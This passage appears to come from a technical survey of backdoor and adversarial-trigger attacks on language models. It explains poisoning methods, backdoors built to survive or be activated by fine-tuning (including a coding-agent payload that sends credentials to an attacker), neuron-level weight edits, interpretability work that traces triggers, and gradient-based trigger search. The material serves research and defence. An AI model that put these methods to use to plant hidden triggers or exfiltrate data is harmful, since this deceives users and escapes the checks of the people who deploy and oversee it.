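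Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam is hard to disguise because it contains strong signals of its own, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. The emails are also long, averaging 328 words against 11 for the review sentences, and even inserting 30 trigger words per email did not make up for that. The tuning may have contributed too, since they chose the penalty's strength and the number of training steps on film reviews and reused them for spam. Other attacks on Enron, described below, did much better, so the nature of spam can't be the whole explanation.

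### Poisoning the early layers

BERT processes text through 12 layers, and fine-tuning mostly changes the later ones. Plain poisoning does too, because it computes its loss from the output of the last layer. The backdoor therefore ends up in the layers that the user's fine-tuning will change most.

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, moved it earlier by computing the loss after every layer:

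$$L = \sum_{i} \Big[ L_P\big(F(\hat{H}_i),\, y^{*}\big) + L_{FT}\big(F(H_i),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here H-i is layer i's representation of a clean text, Ĥ-i is its representation of the same text with the trigger, and F is a classifier that all the layers share. To lower this sum, even the first layer has to produce a representation of triggered text that F classifies as the attacker's label.

Li and colleagues tested the attack against a user whose learning rate was five times Kurita and colleagues' standard setting. When the attacker knew the user's film-review data, plain poisoning flipped 12.0% of labels, RIPPLe 18.0% and layerwise poisoning 56.5%, against 8.9% for an unpoisoned model. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RIPPLe because it omits embedding surgery, the technique that had held up best under high learning rates. Layerwise poisoning was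 less effective when the user's task was classifying long IMDb reviews and the attacker had only the short sentences as a stand-in, flipping just 15.0% of labels.

They also trained triggers made of two tokens, neither of which works alone. A defender who tries every token one at a time would miss such a trigger, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs. Splitting the trigger lowered the attack's success rate by two points on the review sentences but raised it from 48.4% to 72.4% on Enron.

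### Backdoors that don't depend on the task

An attacker using any of these methods has to guess the user's task, since a backdoor that forces the label "positive" is useless in a spam filter. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* by tying each trigger to a vector inside the model instead of to a label.

A user who turns BERT into a classifier normally takes the vector that BERT outputs for a text and adds a small classification layer on top. Zhang and colleagues continued BERT's pre-training with an extra loss. Whenever a trigger τ appears, the output vector must equal a fixed vector v-τ, whatever the rest of the text says. If f is the pre-trained model and g is the user's classification layer, the label for a triggered text becomes

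$$g\big(f(x \oplus \tau)\big) \approx g(v_\tau)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so every text with that trigger gets the same label.

The attacker doesn't know in advance which label that will be, because it depends on how the user randomly initialises g. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with vectors far apart, to make it likely that each label had at least one. The attacker can find out which trigger produces which label by sending each trigger by itself to the finished classifier and reading the answer, which takes six text queries.

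The extra training used a corpus of books and no labelled data from any task. On the film-review sentences, the best trigger for "positive" then succeeded 100% of the time, and the best trigger for "negative" succeeded 93.0% of the time. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an unpoisoned BERT. On Enron, 92.5% of spam passed as legitimate at the learning rate Kurita and colleagues had used.

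The 93.0% average had a standard deviation of about 14 points across five fine-tuning runs, and one of the six triggers was noticeably weaker than the rest. Rarity again mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used triggers that occurred in the user's data, success fell sharply, to below 20% on Enron. Higher learning rates also weakened the attack. The attack suits classifiers with few labels, because it cannot target every label when a task has more labels than triggers. Zhang and colleagues did not test models that generate text.

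### Newer language models

Users often fine-tune current open-weight models more than once and for different purposes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested backdoors under these conditions on small models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3.2 families. The payload was a refusal to answer. They planted the backdoor with poisoned film-review prompts, then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, as a cautious user might to remove a backdoor, and then on programming and school mathematics.

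Their attack, P-Trojan, also aligns gradients, but it does so by changing the trigger. Let G-b(τ) be the gradient of the backdoor loss when the trigger is τ, and let G-c be the gradient of the loss on clean film-review prompts. The attacker looks for the trigger that makes the two point in the most similar direction:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; \frac{G_b(\tau)\cdot G_c}{\lVert G_b(\tau)\rVert \, \lVert G_c\rVert}$$

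The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cui and colleagues take the gradients with respect to the last layer's representation of each token, because comparing gradients across all the weights would take far more computation. They swap tokens in the trigger, recompute the similarity and keep the best candidate. They then plant the backdoor through ordinary poisoned fine-tuning with the optimised trigger. The search determines the tokens, so the attacker can't choose an innocent-looking word as the trigger.

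In one comparison, an ordinary rare-token trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success stayed at 100%. The gap was wider on the larger models. The table includes a trigger that Cui and colleagues optimised only to make the payload likely, without regard to alignment.

| Model | Trigger | Success at release | After clean film reviews | After code and mathematics |
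|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised for the payload | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised for alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Optimised for the payload | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Optimised for alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, the aligned trigger still worked 99% of the time at the end of fine-tuning. Backdoors that Cui and colleagues made by editing weights directly also persisted, but they had worked only 49% to 69% of the time before fine-tuning.

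The rare-token backdoor on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0%, but it had worked less than half the time at release. The drop from 87% to 4% on LLaMA is better evidence that clean fine-tuning removes ordinary backdoors.

A bigger problem with the 100% figures is that clean-up on film reviews may be close to the best case for the attacker, who had aligned the trigger with the gradient of that same task. Cui and colleagues describe it as the worst case, since the user trains on the task that the attacker poisoned. The later training on code and mathematics also included some clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Without those reviews, the backdoor's success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%.

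Cui and colleagues' own theory predicts something like this. They derive an upper bound on the backdoor loss after the user's training changes the weights by an amount δ, whose size is at most Δ:

$$L_b(\theta+\delta) \;\le\; L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G \cos(G_b, G_c)$$

Here β, υ and G are positive constants. The bound holds only if the model gets no worse at the clean task, a condition that failed when the film reviews were missing. The protective last term grows in proportion to Δ, while the harmful middle term grows in proportion to Δ², so the guarantee becomes useless if training runs long enough.

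In other tests, the attack's success rate stayed at 98% or more when the training order was reversed, with code and mathematics first. A backdoor planted through mathematics problems instead of film reviews also persisted fully. But the attack noticeably reduced mathematics performance. After all its training, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41% on the mathematics test, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. A detector that used the model's internal activations flagged 99% of triggered inputs, but also 10% of clean ones. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

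#### Coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied backdoors in models of up to 30 billion parameters that act as software-engineering agents, reading and editing files and running commands. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software it would run in, but had none of the user's training data.

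An ordinary backdoor worked on 100% of triggered tests at release. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked on 8% of them in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Even a 7% success rate is high for a payload that steals credentials.

Zhan and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor before release, returning to RIPPLe's approach of keeping the trigger and adjusting the weights. They avoided second derivatives with a neat substitution. Let ĝ be the gradient of the backdoor loss, scaled to length 1. The attacker computes the loss on benign examples after a small imaginary step ε that would strengthen the backdoor:

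$$L_{FT}(\theta - \varepsilon\hat{g}) \;\approx\; L_{FT}(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\hat{g}\cdot\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$$

Training to lower the left-hand side raises the dot product on the right, which is what the attacker wants. The full method adds two terms, one that lowers the backdoor loss itself and one that preserves ordinary behaviour. Without the first, the backdoor's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning was 5%, and without the second it was zero.

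With all three terms, success after fine-tuning rose to 21%, 74% and 37% for the three sizes. Further training by the user, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for solving programming tasks, changed these figures by at most two percentage points. Zhan and colleagues note that the code-writing backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), also survived reinforcement learning aimed at safety.

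A developer who benchmarked the backdoored 30-billion-parameter model would probably have discarded it for poor performance, whatever the cause. The model solved 101 of 300 tasks before the attack. Planting the ordinary backdoor cut this to 20, and the user's later training did not repair the damage. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the tasks at the start and 27 by the end, so its user would have had less reason for suspicion.

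A backdoor that wasn't hardened against fine-tuning may or may not survive it. Wen and colleagues found that their length-triggered backdoor, which leaks the system prompt, still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. In *You Are the Trigger*, however, fine-tuning on clean data removed the speaker-activated backdoor.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) turns the user's fine-tuning from an obstacle for the attacker into the trigger. The models behave normally when downloaded but start misbehaving after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data, and no special input is needed.

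The attack works on the two-level problem more directly than RIPPLe does, by simulating the user's training. At each step, the attacker copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on a general set of instructions, and measures how far the copy is from the unwanted behaviour. The attacker then computes the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights and applies it to the original weights. This ignores how the 50 steps themselves depend on the starting point, but it works well enough in practice. The complete loss is

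$$\lambda_1\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{FT}_{50}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta + \varepsilon) + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

L-adv is low when the model misbehaves. The middle term computes L-adv after adding random noise ε to the weights, which prepares the model for kinds of fine-tuning that the simulation doesn't cover. The KL term measures how much the unmodified weights' outputs differ from those of a well-behaved reference model, and minimizing it keeps the published version looking harmless.

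One payload inserted a brand name into answers. Before fine-tuning, the compromised versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did this in 0.3% of answers. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on medical questions, the rates were 48.3% and 43.8%, respectively. With mathematics data instead, they were 27.5% and 65.3%. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset left both rates below 1%, probably because such data directly teaches the model to answer normally.

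Another payload was compliance with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the compromised Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of them, slightly less than the original model. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it complied with 94.7%. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals anyway, but the untampered model complied with 24.2% after the same training.

Gloaguen and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's choices. In the brand-name experiment with medical questions, success on Llama-3.2-1B averaged 43.6% at a learning rate close to a popular software library's default, but 4.8% at a fifth of that rate and 0.6% at double that rate. Switching to SGD, another common optimiser, reduced success to 0.4%, and using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the weights, reduced it to 8.8%. Longer training reduced it much less, to 31.1% after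 10,000 steps. Since many users keep default settings, the attack could still work against a fair number of them.

The simulation takes a lot of compute, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested nothing larger than 3 billion parameters. They report that the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. A user who repeats the safety tests on the fine-tuned model therefore has a good chance of noticing it, but tests on the downloaded weights alone would miss it.

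## Where in the weights does a backdoor sit, and how few need to change?

Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight in a model a little, so a backdoor learned from poisoned examples could be spread across all of them. An attacker who can edit the weights directly can confine the backdoor to one place, and changing about 0.001% of the weights can be enough.

### One word's embedding

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed only the trigger word's embedding in a BERT classifier. That embedding makes up 768 of the model's about 110 million weights, or roughly 0.0007%.

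Kurita and colleagues' embedding surgery also replaced the trigger's embedding, but they then trained the rest of the model. Yang and colleagues change only the embedding, using the gradient to find one that makes the existing network choose the attacker's label. This resembles the search for a universal adversarial trigger, but that search is limited to tokens already in the vocabulary, whereas Yang and colleagues can set their trigger word's embedding to almost any 768 numbers. A prompt can't do this because it only selects embeddings from the model's table and never changes them.

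Since no other weights change, a text without the trigger word gets exactly the same prediction as before. The attacker therefore doesn't need data from the user's task to protect clean accuracy, so Yang and colleagues could insert the trigger into sentences from Wikipedia instead. They reason that a trigger which forces the label in every sequence of words must also force it in film reviews. Nobody can test every sequence, so they use general text as a substitute. They report that the attack almost never failed on sentiment analysis or on tasks that compare two sentences.

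They also kept the embedding's magnitude the same, so a check for unusually large embeddings would miss the change. TrojFM, a 2024 attack on larger pre-trained models, likewise trains only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens.

### Editing a stored association

Other edits borrow from research on correcting facts in language models. That research treats some weight matrices as lookup tables, in which one pattern of internal activity retrieves another. An editor changes a matrix so that one chosen pattern retrieves something new, while most others retrieve what they did before.

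BadEdit (2024) plants a backdoor in this way by changing a few matrices, with the trigger in place of a subject and the payload in place of a fact. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that such edits control the output less exactly as the intended text gets longer. This matters little for a one-word label, but it is a problem for a computer command, where every character must be correct.

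In a 2023 demonstration, Mithril Security edited an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, to repeat a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The edited model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed normal.

### A few dormant neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, wanted to make AI agents produce exact commands. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons.

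A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block made up of thousands of neurons. If h is the running vector as it enters the block, then in most current models neuron n adds

$$\mathrm{silu}(g_n\cdot h)\;(u_n\cdot h)\;d_n$$

The neuron's weights are the three vectors g, u and d. The silu function turns large negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, so g largely determines when the neuron is active. The vector d determines what the neuron adds to the stream.

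Lazarus repurposes last-block neurons that contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers. Each one stays nearly inactive until the trigger appears, then raises the probability of one payload token. A seven-token payload therefore takes about seven neurons.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for operating a computer terminal. Each neuron has three weight vectors, usually with about 4,000 numbers each in a model of this size, so the edit changes roughly 84,000 of 8 billion weights, or 0.001%.

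Large models seem to have many neurons to spare. Zeng and colleagues suppressed 128 neurons at once in the last block of Nemotron, and did the same in Qwen3.6-27B. In both models the average KL divergence from the original outputs stayed below 0.001. A standard inequality converts this into a limit on how far the next-token probabilities moved:

$$\text{average shift} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.001} \approx 0.022$$

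On average, then, the probability of any set of possible next tokens changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that one neuron per payload token is enough under certain conditions, mainly that a flat boundary can separate the model's internal state at each step of the payload from its states at other times. This condition is plausible because simple linear classifiers could often distinguish triggered contexts from benign ones. But some classifiers did better than chance even when the text stopped before the trigger, so they were partly relying on the surrounding context.

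#### How often it works

In the tests below, the trigger was an ordinary string that appeared during the agent's work. The examples are recorded agent runs and other prompts that Zeng and colleagues used to fit the edit.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
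| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in test runs without the trigger. For Nemotron, more examples mostly helped preserve normal behaviour, while for Qwen they mostly made the attack more reliable.

The success rates measure how often the model predicted the full payload in recorded contexts, not how often an agent carried out an attack. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which a backdoored Nemotron agent spent three turns repairing a web server as asked. When the server returned a routine connection error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. This shows the attack can work in practice, but one demonstration can't establish a success rate.

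An agent's software also runs a command only if the model writes it in the right format. Zeng and colleagues fitted a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B to several formats at once. The edited model predicted the whole command in 75% of tests with one agent program and 26% with another, both of which they had used for fitting. With a third program, whose format they had not used for fitting, it did so in 40% of tests. An attacker who doesn't know which program the victim uses would therefore do worse than the results in the table.

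Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks". Two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B each completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so the four-task gap could easily be chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited models' single-attempt accuracy was zero to about four percentage points lower. A user without the original model's scores would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

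#### The access it takes

The attacker has to be able to change the model's weights before someone deploys it, but doesn't need control over the agent's software, instructions or computer. The attack takes little computation, because the attacker trains only the edited neurons, for a few hundred steps at most. The necessary expertise may also be getting easier to obtain. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, came up with the central idea autonomously in February 2026.

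The hard part for an attacker is getting write access to the weights. With an open-weight model, the attacker still has to get others to use the altered copy. With a closed model, the attacker could be an employee. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* adds that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could also provide access. It also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, says that the research justifies preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

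A fine-tuning service doesn't offer this kind of access, and a prompt offers even less. Malicious instructions in a prompt or a web page can make an agent run a command, but they have to be in the input, where a filter can look for them. After a Lazarus edit, a harmless input, such as a log that contains a certain date, can make the agent run the command.

### Tracing a trigger through the model

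An attacker who edits the weights directly knows which ones hold the backdoor, but when a backdoor comes from training, researchers have to find it by experiment. One method is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which ones affect the output.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this to Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

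Lasnier and colleagues concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information from one token's position to another. They ran a model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, another Latin phrase of the same length. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from runs with the real trigger, and measured the effect on y, the first token of the French continuation:

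$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, one head patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

For example, if patching a head raises the probability of the French token from 1% to 10%, Δ is about 2.3. A large Δ means the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

They repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing French passages with English ones. This identified the heads that normally represent the language of the text. They then took the ten most important heads from each experiment and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across the three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Random lists would give an index below 0.01.

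The language heads were also much the same for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the backdoor training probably didn't create these heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses components the model already had for choosing a language. The model detects the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers, and most of the shared heads come later.

The overlap is convincing, but the heads' importance is less clear for French. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the model became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but French prediction barely changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to predict it. If so, a head can carry the trigger's signal without being necessary for the payload.

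Disabling those heads to remove the backdoor also damages the model's ordinary German.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

Attention heads often do several jobs at once, so Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller units in the same models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

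$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j v_j$$

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant, v-j is the direction of feature j, and h-j is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the h-j are zero for any given token.

A feature that is active after the French trigger might represent the trigger, the French language, or a request to translate. Antoun and colleagues therefore compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with random training text. They used the F1 score to measure how well each feature singled out the triggered prompts.

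They then tested whether the features control the behaviour. They set features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model still switched language, and added a feature's direction to clean prompts to see whether it switched without a trigger.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from the attention output, the feed-forward block and the residual stream all detected the French trigger with F1 scores of 100. Adding a residual-stream feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time, but adding a feature from the attention output or the feed-forward block did so at most 2% of the time. In the run with the 89% result, removing the selected residual features also cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. In another run, an attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features had no effect.

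These are the best results from many autoencoders at each location, so they show that the residual stream can provide control, but not that every autoencoder trained on it will.

The final layer's features mostly reflected an output that earlier layers had already determined. The best French feature there activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that only 19% of its activations were correct detections. Removing the selected features didn't stop the switch to French.

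Suppressing a backdoor was also easier than reproducing it. Removing one set of residual features reduced the switch to German from 92% of triggered prompts to zero, but in a layer-by-layer test, adding a feature to clean prompts never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained on text without triggers found a feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The model evidently has a direction for German that the other autoencoders did not isolate.

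That experiment also comes closest to the situation of a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The autoencoders found features that control the output language, but not the route from the trigger to that language. In the main experiments, Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and had trained the autoencoders on text that contained them.

### Backdoors learned in fine-tuning

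Gaperon's developers planted its backdoors in pre-training, so the circuits might differ in a model backdoored through fine-tuning. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on poisoned data.

Each attention head can be scored by its effect on the backdoor. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes this score as the average change in the attacker's chosen output when the head's output is set to zero. Disabling the top-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, cut the attack success rate by more than 90%.

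Yu and colleagues then combined the heads' outputs into a single "backdoor vector". Adding it at one point in the model made the model produce the payload on nearly 100% of clean inputs, and subtracting it reduced the attack success rate on triggered inputs to nearly zero.

These results seem to conflict with Antoun and colleagues' finding that attention features rarely control the behaviour, but the two studies used different methods. Yu and colleagues disabled whole heads throughout the model, whereas Antoun and colleagues removed selected features in one layer at a time, which leaves other routes for the signal. Both studies found that a single direction can switch a backdoor on. Yu and colleagues' score requires knowing the attacker's chosen output and having inputs that produce it, so it is more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

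### Shared and dedicated circuits

Researchers don't agree on which components matter most. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that the feed-forward blocks were the most important to the backdoor mechanism. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in backdoored versions of BERT concentrates on the trigger when it is present and looks normal otherwise. The models, payloads and methods differ, so there may be no single answer.

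Most of this work also concerns triggers that are fixed words or phrases. Wen and colleagues estimated how much each token contributed to a backdoored model's answer. When the trigger was "cf", nearly all the contribution came from that token. When the trigger was the length of the input, the contribution was spread over the text around and after the point where the input became long enough to activate the backdoor. A defender looking for one suspicious token would not find one in that case, although they caution that this kind of attribution only shows a correlation.

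Language switching is a convenient payload because it is harmless and easy to measure, but Gaperon can already switch languages, so training only has to connect the trigger to an existing ability. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

Lazarus shows that a backdoor doesn't have to share components with the model's normal behaviour. Its neurons use the model's existing representations to respond to the trigger, but they serve no other purpose. In principle, a defender could delete them with little effect on normal behaviour, though Zeng and colleagues caution that the neurons' dormancy doesn't guarantee that a given pruning method will remove the payload. A defender who finds the heads behind Gaperon's German trigger has a harder choice, because the model also uses them to write German.

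## How are universal adversarial triggers found, and what does the gradient contribute?

Wallace and colleagues find a universal adversarial trigger by minimising the expected loss for the attacker's label over a whole dataset of reviews, so the same tokens have to work across all of them. Fooling the classifier about a single review is easier, but the attacker would have to repeat the search for each new one.

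Nobody can average over every possible review, so Wallace and colleagues searched on one set of examples and measured success on another.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attack on an image classifier can adjust pixels gradually, for example by raising a brightness from 120 to 121, which lowers the loss slightly, and then repeating the step. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them in small steps. Their embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can compute a direction in which the loss would fall, but a small step in that direction nearly always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. Only an attacker with write access, as in Yang and colleagues' attack, can put such a vector into the model's embedding table.

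One workaround is to take the gradient step and then switch to the token with the nearest embedding. Wallace and colleagues tried this, but it converged more slowly than a method they adapted from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which estimates the effect of replacing one token directly with another.

Let e be the embedding of the token now in some position of the trigger, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. With everything else fixed, the loss is a function of that one embedding, and a first-order approximation around e gives

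$$L(e') - L(e) \;\approx\; (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

This is the same approximation that Kurita and colleagues used, applied to the input instead of the weights. The gradient is the same for every candidate in that position, so one gradient is enough to score the whole vocabulary.

For example, suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, the current one is (0, 0) and the gradient there is (0.4, −0.2).

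| Candidate embedding | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.2) | −0.6 |
| (−2, −2) | −2 × 0.4 + (−2) × (−0.2) | −0.4 |

The attacker wants the loss to fall, so (−1, 1) looks best.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new token, which may be far away. Suppose the true loss also curves upward, by 0.1 times the squared distance from the starting point. The swap to (−1, 1) then lowers the loss by 0.4 instead of 0.6. The swap to (−2, −2), which is further away, raises it by 0.4, although the estimate predicted a fall. Attackers therefore use the estimate to shortlist tokens, then run the model to choose among them.

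Ebrahimi and colleagues developed the method for a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. They describe each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place for that character and 0 everywhere else. This amounts to the same calculation, because a model gets an embedding by multiplying a one-hot vector by its embedding table. If o-w is the entry for token w, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_w} = e_w \cdot \nabla_e L$$

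and the difference between two such entries is the estimated effect of swapping one token for the other.

In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a story about the Soweto township from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. When up to 10% of an article's characters could be changed, the classifier made errors with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

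Ebrahimi and colleagues had to work out their edits separately for each article. Whole words were also much harder to swap, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a review means. With rules to preserve the meaning, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Wallace and colleagues avoid this difficulty by putting the trigger in front of the unchanged review.

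### The search loop

For the film-review classifier, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose the trigger's length and fill it with a common word. Wallace and colleagues started from "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of reviews, compute the loss for the attacker's label, and average its gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at one position, and shortlist those with the lowest estimated loss.
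4. Try each shortlisted token in the trigger, run the model on the batch, and keep the token that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. Move to the next position, and go round again with new batches until the loss stops falling.

The shortlist for film reviews had 20 tokens. Wallace and colleagues also tried beam search, which carries several of the best triggers forward at once. It made little or no difference for classifiers but helped considerably against question-answering models.

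Searches that started from different random words ended with similar losses. An ordinary model therefore seems to have many triggers of about the same strength, whereas a backdoor has the one its attacker chose and perhaps some close variants of it.

The attacker can only send text, and a model that splits words into pieces may tokenize that text differently from the tokens the search selected. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted the trigger back into text and tokenized it again after each replacement, but they found that this rarely affected triggers of three to six tokens.

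### What the gradient saves

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trigger of 20 positions, there are 50,000 × 20, or one million, possible single substitutions. To find the best one exactly without gradients, an attacker would have to run the model a million times on every example in the batch. A single backward pass computes the gradient at all 20 positions, and ranking the substitutions then takes only multiplication and addition. Wallace and colleagues found that this arithmetic took less compute than running any of their models once.

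*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) uses settings common in later work on chat models: a 20-token trigger, a shortlist of 256 candidates per position, and 512 substitutions checked at each step. The table shows the computation required for one step on one example.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Try every substitution | 1,000,000 | 0 |
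| Rank by gradient, then check 512 | 513 | 1 |

Over 500 steps, this reduces the number of forward passes per example from 500 million to about 256,000, a factor of nearly 2,000. The faster method can miss the best substitution, though, because the ranking is approximate and the 512 candidates tested are a random tenth of the shortlist.

The gradient makes the search efficient but isn't strictly necessary. Step 4 uses only the actual loss, which an attacker can calculate from the model's probabilities for the relevant outputs, without access to the weights. An attacker without gradients can draw up the shortlist some other way and use more queries, and later researchers have built attacks that do this.

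Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their gradient-based attack succeeded more often than one that sent the classifier random character changes. But random changes are a poor way to use queries, so the comparison probably overstates the gradient's value.

### Results in 2019

Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" made the film-review classifier, an LSTM, label most positive reviews as negative. A trigger found for the opposite error lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The classifiers and question-answering models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, including this one, predate fine-tuned transformers, so the figures are mainly useful as history and for comparing triggers with one another.

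#### One word against sentence pairs

Wallace and colleagues got their strongest result on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They searched for a single word to put in front of the second sentence, using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. They kept a third model out of the search to test whether the word also worked on it. The table shows accuracy on pairs whose correct label is entailment.

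| Word added | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

The held-out model did as badly as the other two, although the trigger search had not used its gradients. However, it was similar to them. It had the same architecture as one of them, with ELMo embeddings added, and was trained on the same dataset.

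A reader who saw "nobody" in front of the second sentence might well decide that it no longer followed from the first, so some of these errors are debatable. That objection is weaker for "championship", which still made Decomposable Attention label 98.4% of the entailment pairs neutral.

Accuracy fell much less on pairs that really were contradictions. The five best words lowered it by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 to 19 points for the other two models.

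#### False answers to questions

SQuAD is a dataset of paragraphs with questions that a model answers by selecting a phrase from the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer, such as "january 2014" for every question that begins with "when". They then searched for words to put around it so that a model would select the false answer whenever the whole sequence was placed before a paragraph. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the false answer exactly.

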